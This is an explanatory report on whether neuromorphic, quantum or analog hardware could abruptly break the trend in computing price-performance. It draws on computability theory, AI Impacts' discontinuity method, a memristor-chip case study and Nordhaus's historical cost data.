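# Whether neuromorphic, quantum or other new hardware could cause an abrupt jump in computing capability

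## Early computing theory and what has changed since

For decades, engineers have made computing hardware cheaper and faster at a fairly regular pace, and most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on that pace continuing. Building AI systems takes enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, so the price of an operation largely determines how big a system a given budget can pay for. The usual measure is price-performance, the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, and the rate at which it has been improving is its baseline trend. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts price-performance years ahead of that trend. For example, if price-performance doubles every two years, a new chip that multiplied it by ten would deliver more than six years of progress at once, and a forecast based on the old trend would be wrong by about that much.

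Several kinds of hardware might conceivably cause an abrupt jump in computing capability. Neuromorphic chips borrow features of nervous systems, analog and optical devices calculate with continuous quantities such as current or light, and quantum computers use the physics of very small systems. Advocates often call these a new paradigm, meaning a break with the theory that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and others worked out in the 1930s and 1940s. How much of a break is possible depends on what that theory left open.

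### Turing's machine and the stored program

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) began with a person doing sums on paper and reduced this activity to its basic parts. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or carrying one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change to another state.

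Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, and it needs four states. In state A the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state B. In B it moves right again, leaving a blank, and goes into C. In C it prints 1, moves right and goes into D, and in D it moves right and returns to A. (More elaborate machines use the blank squares for rough notes.)

Turing rewrote the table's four rules as a string of letters and then as a single 47-digit number, and showed that any machine of this kind could be described the same way. He then designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other such machine from the start of its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. At each step it looks up the relevant rule in the description and applies it. The universal machine can therefore do a new task when given a new description, without any new machinery, which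 is the principle behind software.

The American logician Alonzo Church developed an equivalent definition of calculation in the same year, using a very different approach. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every calculation for which there is an "effective method". An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to get the result in a finite number of steps. The main evidence for the thesis is that several independent attempts to define calculation produced the same set of functions. It is not a theorem in the ordinary sense, because "effective method" is an informal notion, and Turing thought that all arguments for it were fundamentally appeals to intuition.

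The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses that the thesis concerns human clerks, because in 1936 a "computer" was a person. Whether a physical machine could do more than a clerk can is a separate question, which the entry treats as open.

In 1945 von Neumann wrote a report on a planned electronic computer, the EDVAC, that would store programs as numbers in the same large, rewritable memory as the data. The machine would fetch an instruction from memory, decode it, execute it and go on to the next, using one arithmetic unit and one connection to main memory. Most computers since have followed some version of this stored-program design. It looks like Turing's universal machine in electronic form, and von Neumann lectured on Turing's paper at about that time, but historians have found no solid evidence that he took the design from it. The single connection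 to memory has mattered more and more, because every instruction and every number has to travel across it.

### How cost grows

Turing's definition sets no limit on time. Von Neumann saw that this made it a poor guide to real machines, which must give answers in a limited time. Theorists began studying the problem seriously in the 1960s, and in 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed a dividing line that is still used. It is based on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, written *n*. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and exponential if it is like 2ⁿ, where each extra unit of size doubles the work. The table gives running times on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

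| Size of problem, *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps a user with an *n*³ method far more than a user with a 2ⁿ method. A machine a thousand times faster lets the first user solve a problem ten times as large in the same time, but lets the second increase *n* by only about ten.

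The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is the proposal that "feasible" should mean "polynomial". Its obvious weakness is that a method taking *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, reply that such cases hardly ever arise among problems people care about, and they concede that this is an empirical claim. One of their examples is linear programming, the task of making some total as large as possible under a set of constraints. The first known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Later methods reduced the growth to about *n*⁴, then *n*³·⁵, and now about *n*²·³⁸ (leaving aside a factor for the length of the data). Those gains came from mathematics, and ordinary computers could use them at once, so slower growth in running time does not prove that there is a new kind of machine.

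The extended Church–Turing thesis is the claim that an ordinary computer can simulate any reasonable machine, meaning one that could in principle be built, with at most a polynomial slowdown. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) states this precisely: for any reasonable model of computation, there is a polynomial *p* such that a Turing machine can simulate *T* steps of the model in at most *p*(*T*) steps of its own. Many theorists use a slightly different version that also lets the Turing machine make random choices. In a 2003 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Andrew Yao wrote that if the thesis is true, making future computers more efficient is in principle only a matter of building present designs with better technology.

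The thesis still allows new hardware to be much faster than existing machines, because a polynomial slowdown can be large. If the simulation takes the square of the number of steps, a million steps on the new machine become a trillion on the old one. A millionfold gain would be consistent with the thesis but would invalidate any forecast of AI based on the trend.

### Where new hardware could make a difference

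Hardware could in principle change what machines can compute at all, how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem, or how many resources one operation uses. People who argue about revolutions in computing often fail to distinguish these.

No hardware now being developed as a product is a serious candidate for changing what machines can compute. The machines in the literature that would do so are thought experiments. An accelerating Turing machine does each step in half the time of the one before, so it finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could therefore report whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do in every case. Other proposals rely on gravity slowing time. Quantum computers would not change what is computable, because an ordinary computer can calculate whatever they can, given enough time.

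For some problems, quantum computers could slow the growth in computing resources needed as the inputs get larger. A quantum computer could find the prime factors of a large number in polynomial time, and no one knows how to do this on an ordinary computer. According to *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (2020), the extended thesis "is widely thought to be wrong" for this reason. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) treats actually building such a computer as something that would falsify the thesis.

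The expectation is well founded, but it is still a conjecture, partly because it has not been proved mathematically. Nobody has found a fast method for factoring on an ordinary computer, but that does not show that none exists. *Semantics and simulation of communication in quantum programming* notes that there is no proof that quantum Turing machines are more powerful than ordinary ones. Such a proof would be very hard to find because it would also establish that some problems that need only modest memory take more than polynomial time on an ordinary computer, which theorists have tried and failed to settle for decades.

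The other gap is physical. *How Quantum Computers Fail* (2011), a sceptic's paper about noise in quantum devices, accepts the strong evidence that quantum computers are superior in theory. It also suggests that theses about efficient computation can be read as laws of physics. Someone who reads the extended thesis this way can take its conflict with quantum computing as a reason to doubt that large quantum computers will ever work. Experiments can make one side steadily harder to believe, but they cannot quite settle the question, because the thesis concerns how computation scales as problems grow without limit and any real machine has a fixed size.

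If the extended thesis fails, theorists have a replacement, which holds that no physical device can achieve more than a polynomial speedup over a quantum Turing machine, rather than over an ordinary one. *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* reports that every attempt to disprove this version has failed. Like the original, it appears to imply that no device can efficiently solve the NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many scheduling and routing tasks, in which a fast method for any one problem would yield a fast method for all. Most hard problems would therefore probably remain hard even if quantum computing fully succeeded.

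The case for analog machines is weaker. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) cites a 1986 version of the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a digital computer can simulate any finite analog computer in time polynomial in the resources the analog computer uses. Those resources include the number and precision of its parts, so a device that seems to solve a hard problem instantly offers no advantage if either must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

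The remaining factor is the time and energy each operation takes, which the theory does not limit. AI accelerators, neuromorphic chips and analog or optical devices are mainly designed to reduce these.

### What an operation costs

The basic unit in AI is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. An accelerator is a chip built to do many of them in parallel. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a study of how far the standard kind of silicon chip can improve, puts the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a well-known accelerator, at about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, or roughly 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

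Fetching data can take far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. In Dally and Vishkin, *On the Model of Computation*, a printed debate, the chip designer William Dally says that reading 64 bits takes 0.64 picojoules from a small block of memory close by and 58 picojoules from a 256-megabyte memory on the same chip. Of those 58 picojoules, 57.4 are used to move the address and the data about 15 millimetres each way. Going to another chip adds about 640 more. Dally concludes that theorists should change their models, which commonly count every memory access the same wherever the data are. If he is right, part of the early theory needs repair for reasons unrelated to quantum physics.

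The operations come mostly from neural networks. A neural network is a series of matrix multiplications with a simple step after each. One artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and adds up the results. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. A simple function then adjusts the sum, for instance by replacing a negative sum with zero. A layer consists of many neurons that work on the same inputs, so its weights form a table, or matrix *W*. The whole layer computes *f*(*Wx*), where *x* is the list of inputs and *f* is the simple function, and its output becomes the input of the next layer. Without *f*, multiplying by several matrices in turn would be equivalent to multiplying by one, so a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

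A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights and needs about two million operations. The thousand sums do not depend on one another, so a parallel chip suits the work well. But each weight is used in only one multiplication and one addition for each set of inputs. On the figures above, those two operations use about 1.4 picojoules, while bringing a 16-bit weight from another chip takes about 160. (The comparison is rough, because the H100 figure is an average for a whole chip and Dally's figures describe a different one.) Engineers reduce the energy spent on fetching by reusing weights. If a hundred sets of inputs go through the layer together, each weight is fetched once for two hundred operations. Another way is to put the arithmetic next to the memory or inside it, as several of the new kinds of hardware do.

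Training sets the weights, starting from random values. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with further examples, often billions or trillions of them. Calculating the effect of each weight takes about twice as many operations as running the network forwards, so training takes roughly six operations per weight per example, compared with two for running the network. Training a network of ten billion weights on a trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. At the H100's peak efficiency, this would use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours, but in practice it uses more because chips seldom reach that efficiency.

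Inference is the use of a trained network, with its weights fixed. Hardware that is good at inference may be poor at training, which depends on many small and fairly exact adjustments to the weights. Such a chip would lower the cost of running existing AI systems but not of training new ones.

### Whether there has been a paradigm shift

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularized the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used it for an achievement that a community of researchers takes as the model for its further work. He also used it more broadly for the commitments that come with the model about which problems deserve attention, which methods are respectable, and what counts as a solution. Researchers normally solve puzzles within the paradigm. A shift happens when results that don't fit accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, and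 the community adopts a rival that conflicts with it in important ways, so a better instrument is not in itself a paradigm shift, however useful it is.

By that standard, there is a good case that nothing basic has changed. Today's accelerators run stored programs, and a universal Turing machine with enough tape and time could produce every result they produce. It cannot update a thousand cells at once, as parallel hardware can, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it can still calculate what the cells will do. However, this argument is about what can be computed and covers very little of what a forecaster cares about, which is the resources a computation needs. Even within theory, the study of those resources, which began in the 1960s, added a great deal to Turing's work without overturning any of it.

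Quantum computing comes closer to Kuhn's pattern. It has a shared assumption (the extended Church-Turing thesis), a result that does not seem to fit, and an available rival theory. If large quantum computers work as expected, the theory of efficient computation will have gone through a paradigm shift. The shift would still be narrower than the term suggests, because the existing theory would still hold for ordinary machines and for every problem on which quantum computers offer no advantage.

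Machine learning is another candidate for a paradigm shift, and it qualifies if Kuhn's term is used broadly. For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote the rules. In machine learning they supply examples and a training procedure, and the resulting rules are spread across billions of weights that no one wrote and few people can interpret. This has changed what practitioners do all day, which tasks they think a computer can handle, and what they accept as evidence that a program works. They now accept measured performance on test cases, where they might once have relied on a proof or a reading of the code.

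Deep learning is the largest change in how people program computers, but the neural network is as old as the electronic computer. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons, and claimed that such a network, given a tape and a means of scanning it, could compute what a Turing machine can. Their paper was the only one that von Neumann cited in his 1945 report. McCulloch and Pitts did not supply the training methods that matter now, but the main ideas behind today's deep networks existed by the 1980s and 1990s. What researchers then lacked was mostly data and cheap operations. Deep learning therefore needed no new theory of computation, and it became practical in large part because the cost of an operation fell.

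Looking for a paradigm shift is therefore a poor way to find a discontinuity. A neuromorphic chip that cut the cost of an operation a hundredfold would put price-performance far ahead of its baseline trend without contradicting any theorem. A quantum computer that factored very large numbers could refute the extended Church-Turing thesis but leave the cost of training a neural network unchanged.

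## How to measure whether a gain is abrupt

Whether a hundredfold cut in the cost of an operation is abrupt depends on how fast the cost was already falling. The cut equals two years of progress if the cost was falling tenfold every year, but about 460 years if it was falling by 1% a year. Measuring gains in years of progress at the previous rate also lets us compare technologies as different as chips, ships and explosives.

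### AI Impacts' method

The research group AI Impacts has applied this measure to the history of technology to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have involved abrupt progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they pursued, they chose a metric, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and gathered the successive records. At each new record, they asked what trend someone would have drawn through the earlier ones, usually either a straight line, which adds the same amount each year, or an exponential curve, which multiplies by the same factor each year.

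The size of the jump is the number of years the trend would have needed to make the same gain, minus the number of years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years on the old trend but took 5, so the size of the jump is 95 years. A metric that stays flat for a century and then catches up with its trend has a jump of zero, because the trend would have taken the same century to make that gain.

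AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals more. It also calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the new record clearly departs from an established trend. This judgment matters because a new record can easily land ten years ahead of a line drawn through four scattered points.

The curve chosen for the earlier trend can greatly change how abrupt a gain appears. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, using Royal Navy warships as a proxy for all ships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

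### What the investigation found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends (the project's main page counts 38). Ten events produced large robust discontinuities and five more produced moderate robust ones. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier records were too noisy or sparse for this to be remarkable.

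One of the ten was the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Before it opened in 1858, messages between New York and London went by ship, which took more than a week at best. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. It also worked for only about a month, and was not replaced until 1866. It still counts because the method is based on records, whether or not the technology was reliable afterwards, and a laboratory prototype can also set a record.

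The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. In the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean, it represented 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count on this metric until one could fly the 1,600 miles or so without landing, so years of gradual improvement showed up all at once. Hardware that is useless below some minimum size or reliability could produce a similar jump. Such a jump need not be a surprise, and Grace argues that anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the one that came with intercontinental missiles.

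The switch from copper to optical fibre produced no jump in the total capacity of cables under the Atlantic, which grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and error rates in an image-recognition contest, also had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

Large robust discontinuities appeared in 32% of the trends. The researchers picked technologies because someone suspected a jump, so AI Impacts describes this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary trend will contain one. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by looking at 50 technologies that he regarded as roughly randomly chosen. He put the share with a big discontinuity between 8% and 24%, depending on how many doubtful cases he counted. Even in AI Impacts' sample, only about 14% of all progress came from large robust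 discontinuities.

Another reason not to apply these frequencies to computing is that most of the big jumps were on metrics that had barely been changing, while computing hardware improves very quickly.

### Jumps on a fast trend

For an exponential trend, the size of a discontinuity is

years = ln(jump) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The jump is the new value divided by the value that the trend predicted *for that date*, and the yearly growth factor is 1.49 if the metric grows by 49% a year. Suppose that a new chip has 20 times the price-performance of the best chip of two years ago. On a 49% trend, two years should have brought a factor of 1.49², or 2.2, so the jump is about 9 and the discontinuity is 5.5 years. Someone who forgot the two years and put 20 into the formula would get 7.5.

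The 49% figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the rate of improvement in price-performance for AI chips sold since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. The table shows how much ordinary progress jumps of different sizes would equal at these rates.

| Jump over the trend | Years at 49% | Years at 36% | Years at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 5.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
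| 54-fold | 10 | 13 | 7.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 17 | 22 | 14 |
| 2 × 10¹⁷-fold | 100 | 130 | 79 |

A tenfold gain in price-performance would therefore deliver six years of progress at once. Forecasters would certainly notice, but it would fall well short of even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The size of the jump needed to reach the ten-year threshold is quite uncertain, ranging from 22-fold at the lower end of Epoch AI's interval to 159-fold at the upper end.

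The result also depends on the period used to fit the trend. In Epoch AI's series, price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Measured against a trend fitted only to the slow period, a doubling over the following year would have counted as an 11-year discontinuity, even though it was a normal product cycle.

A jump in price-performance equal to a century of progress at the previous rate is close to impossible. It would mean selling the performance of an H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, for roughly an eighth of a trillionth of a dollar. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest discontinuities AI Impacts found. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts'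 *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump of around 2,250-fold to some 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. On a metric growing by 49% a year, the same jump would equal 19 years of progress.

A change in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem could produce a much larger gain. If a method on ordinary computers needs 2ⁿ steps and a new machine can solve the same problem in *n*³, then at *n* = 30 the new machine needs about 40,000 times fewer steps, which equals 27 years of improvement at 49% a year. The gain equals 73 years at *n* = 60 and 139 years at *n* = 100, and it keeps growing without limit as *n* increases. Even if each step on the new machine took a million times as long, the gain at *n* = 100 would still exceed a century. These gains apply only to that problem, and only if nobody finds a faster method for ordinary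 computers.

### How the answer depends on the metric

The 7,000 years for nuclear weapons refer to explosive energy per kilogram. Estimates of cost show no clear improvement. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 if the cost of developing the bombs is shared among the nine built by then. The same energy from TNT had cost around $10,500 in 1920. These figures are rough, and they favour conventional explosives because they leave out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

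AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible explanation. If people care a lot about a metric, they search hard for improvements, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find, so progress tends to be smooth. The wider collection gives this some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and 0.7 for everything else. (These averages include jumps that were not robust.)

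Buyers of AI hardware care most about something like useful operations per dollar, including the cost of electricity. They care less about individual features such as the delay on one task or the energy used by one part of a chip, which are more like the size of a ship. If the historical pattern holds, announcements of hundredfold gains in such features should be fairly common, but the resulting gains in price-performance should usually be much smaller.

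### A jump or a change of rate

A discontinuity is a single step, after which the metric may improve faster than before, at the old rate, or not at all. The difference between a step and a change in growth rate matters a great deal for long-range forecasts. If one new chip gives a tenfold jump and price-performance then goes back to growing by 49% a year, it will still be ten times what the old trend predicted after twenty years. If there is no jump but price-performance starts to double every year, it will be ten times the old trend in about eight years and about 360 times the old trend in twenty. If a new kind of chip is ten times better but then stops improving, conventional chips that improve by 49% a year will catch up in 5.8 years.

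Rates of progress have changed both with and without a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (conducts electricity with no resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at a temperature this trend would have taken another 140 years to reach, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time jet-propelled cars appeared, then by 164 miles per hour a year, but no single record was as much as ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records.

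Jumps and changes of rate seem to go together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the relationship is real, forecasters should expect more rapid progress after an abrupt gain in hardware. A single new record cannot show whether the rate has changed, so AI Impacts generally waited for a second surprising record in a row before treating the faster growth as the new trend.

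### Checking a reported speed-up

The formula is only as good as the jump that goes into it, which in the case of new hardware usually comes from the people who built it. There are five things to check:

- Both machines did the same task. A chip built for one calculation will nearly always beat a general-purpose chip at it.
- Both reached the same accuracy, since a rougher answer is cheaper.
- The rival was the best conventional hardware available at the time, running good software. An old or badly programmed GPU makes any newcomer look fast.
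- The comparison covered the whole system. Moving data often costs more than arithmetic, so a figure for the arithmetic alone can leave out most of the bill.
- The developers measured the result on working hardware. Simulations and projections tend to omit whatever goes wrong in a real device.

A chip from Peking University shows how much difference these checks can make. Cai, Tao, Xie and colleagues reported in *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (*Science*, July 2026) that the chip was 50 to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 at reconstructing the surface of the brain. The headline of Chik (2026), *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, used the top of the range.

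The task is to turn a simple closed surface into the folded surface of a particular person's brain. A neural network specifies how each point should move, and the computer moves the points in many small steps. It estimates the error at each step and adjusts the step length to keep the error within a limit. On ordinary hardware, about a quarter of the delay comes from moving the network's weights between memory and processor, according to Zheng and Valov (2026) in *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, the Chinese translation of a commentary in *Science*. The new chip avoids this transfer by doing the arithmetic inside the memory array that holds the weights, a method called in-memory computing.

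The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a phase-change memristor, a component made of a material that heat can switch between crystalline and disordered states. This conductance drifts over time, which normally corrupts the weights. Cai and colleagues, who built and ran the chip, controlled the drift and used it to set the length of each step, so the chip does not have to search for a suitable length.

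The comparison with the A100 passes the first check reasonably well, since both machines ran this kind of reconstruction from end to end. It does not show that the chip would be good at other work, such as training a language model. Accuracy is harder to judge. Zheng and Valov say the speed-up applies at the error limit and level of surface detail that the paper used. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the chip did well on two standard measures of the distance between surfaces, but gives no scores for either machine. Zheng and Valov also list open questions, including whether the controlled drift stays stable over a wider range of temperatures and how much accumulated error the method can tolerate in long use.

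The speed-up depends most on which hardware is used for comparison. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since released several faster generations. It is also a general-purpose chip, and other engineers had already built specialised hardware for this type of calculation. Against the best of that hardware, Cai and colleagues report a speed-up of 3.8 to 36 times, with 12 to 25 times less power. Both ends of that speed-up range are about a thirteenth of the corresponding figures for the A100. The two ranges may not cover the same runs, but the gap suggests that much of the headline figure comes from building a chip for one job, which does not require memristors.

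The paper times the whole system end to end, which counts in its favour. But Peking University's figure of 0.28 square millimetres covers only the area of the memory arrays, and nobody can work out the device's price-performance without a price for the complete device. The university's claim that the chip matches the speed of the brain also needs qualifying. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds, which is fast compared with signalling in the brain, but Chik reports that reconstructing a surface takes up to half a second. The comparison with the A100 is partly an estimate, because it rests on "hardware measurements and simulations".

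If speed at this task had followed the 49% trend, a gain of 50 to 478 times would represent 10 to 15 years of progress. About six of those years of progress would have happened between 2020 and 2026 anyway, which leaves roughly 4 to 9 years. The comparison with specialised hardware gives 3 to 9 years. These figures are illustrations, because the 49% describes the price-performance of AI chips in general and no one has published a long series of records for reconstructing brain surfaces. AI Impacts would need at least two earlier records to set a trend before it scored the chip on speed at this task. There is so far no result to score on price-performance, the metric that matters for forecasts of AI.

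## What earlier changes of hardware did to the trend

Records of the cost of computation go back more than 150 years. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006, with those of clerks using pencil and paper. One unit of computing power is the speed of a clerk, roughly someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

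The series links different measures, because the tasks change from adding columns of figures to running modern test programs. To check whether errors had built up across these links, a colleague of Nordhaus's ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By this direct test, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk. The linked series gave 410 billion, which is very close for a comparison over such a large range.

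The inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the decline after 1945. The table shows Nordhaus's logarithmic rates converted to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Newest hardware in use | Yearly growth in computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical calculators, then relays | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 57% |
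| 1955–1965 | Transistors | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | Integrated circuits | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 84% |

### The break in the 1940s

Mechanical calculators did little to change the trend. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with a calculator added a column of figures six times as fast as a clerk without one. By the 1930s, after more than half a century of commercial development, the best ordinary machines had perhaps a tenfold advantage over a skilled clerk. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion still beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five.

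Growth then accelerated sharply. Nordhaus's best estimate of the date is 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data about as well. Relays (switches moved by electromagnets) appear in the series only from 1939 to 1944, and vacuum tubes, which switch current with no moving parts, appear from 1942. The two overlap too closely to separate their early contributions, but rapid growth continued through the 1950s with machines that used tubes.

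The rate of progress certainly changed, but it is harder to tell whether there was also a jump, because Nordhaus's regression fits connected sloping lines, which can show a change of slope but not a step. In a rough comparison of typical machines, median speed rose 94-fold between 1900–1939 and the 1940s, while the cost of a computation fell only 3.6-fold because the new machines were so expensive. At the average rate of progress since manual calculation, the gain in speed would put the 1940s about 90 years ahead of trend, and the gain in cost about 35 years ahead. At the regression's 0.6% rate, the figure for cost would be nearly 190 years.

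The 1940s probably saw at least a moderate discontinuity in price-performance, but not a robust one. These medians combine many machines, and estimates for the earliest devices differ by as much as a factor of three, which is almost as large as the fall in cost itself. The much larger gain in speed fits the pattern in AI Impacts' collection, where single features jump more often than price-performance does.

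### From transistors to microprocessors

Once computation per dollar was growing by 57% a year, a ten-year discontinuity would have required a machine about 90 times better than the trend predicted. The transistor fell far short of that. It completely replaced the vacuum tube and brought a large jump in computations per kilowatt-hour, but the growth rate of computation per dollar went from 57% to 53% a year, which is not a statistically significant difference.

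Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, also produced no visible jump. Nordhaus counts them with transistors, so his series does not isolate their effect. Growth slowed in the 1960s and 1970s as integrated circuits spread, and Nordhaus could not explain why.

The microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip, appeared in 1971. Growth in computation per dollar was at its slowest in 1975–1985 and then rose to 110% a year, the only statistically clear acceleration after 1945. By 1995, computation was nearly 200 times cheaper than the previous decade's rate would have predicted. Nordhaus points out that the gains came from steady improvement of an existing technology, the stored-program computer built on descendants of Intel's first microprocessor, and no new kind of device arrived in 1985 to explain them. Microprocessors plausibly needed about fifteen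 years to become good and common enough to set the price of computing. If so, anyone judging the microprocessor by the trend in 1980 would have seen no effect.

Other data show a broadly similar trend. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four collections of prices and found that instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, after small and ambiguous growth before then. Two of the four collections rely on the same earlier dataset, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Measured in FLOP/s, the best long series shows a tenfold gain only every 7.7 years. AI Impacts did not score computing hardware for discontinuities, so it has no figures to compare with the years given above for the 1940s.

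### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had been doubling every year. He later lowered the rate, and in the usual version of Moore's law the number doubles about every two years. The law describes only transistor density, though people often use it as shorthand for all progress in computing. The cost of computing began falling rapidly twenty years before Moore's observation. From 1982 to 2001, by Nordhaus's measure, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied.

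Part of the reason was Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's length and width to 70% of their former size, halving its area, and lowers the voltage to 70% as well, the transistor can switch about 40% more often while using half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip, and it gives off no more heat than before. For decades, each generation of chips was therefore denser and faster.

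Until around 2004, designers reduced the voltage as they shrank transistors. They could not keep doing this because at very low voltages transistors leak current when they are supposed to be off. With the voltage fixed, shrinking the transistors and raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them.

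Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a study from Cambridge's Bennett Institute, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They used chip prices where Nordhaus used the prices of whole computers, so the two series do not join exactly. For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, they found that computation per dollar grew by 57% a year in 2000–2005, 23% in 2005–2015 and only 3% in 2015–2022. (The paper prints these as base-10 logarithmic rates, which look much smaller.)

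The 3% figure is an average of results from four tests, which moved in different directions. On the two that measure how many tasks a chip completes in a given time, computation per dollar still grew by 10% to 13% a year. On a test of how quickly a chip finishes one task with fractional numbers, the cost of computation rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work, and later the pandemic's disruption of supply, pushed prices up.

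When a trend is slower, a smaller jump is enough to break it. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware took 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper. At that rate, a device only 4 to 10 times better than the trend would have counted as a ten-year discontinuity.

### Fast and slow lanes

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) argues that slow progress in general-purpose chips also makes specialised ones more attractive. A chip designed for one kind of calculation usually gets a single large gain from leaving out everything that calculation does not need. Whether that gain repays the cost of design depends on how soon general-purpose chips catch up. The paper cites official figures in which their performance per dollar rose 48% a year in 2000–2004 and less than 10% a year after 2008. At 10% a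 year, they would take 24 years to close a tenfold gap, compared with about six years at 48%.

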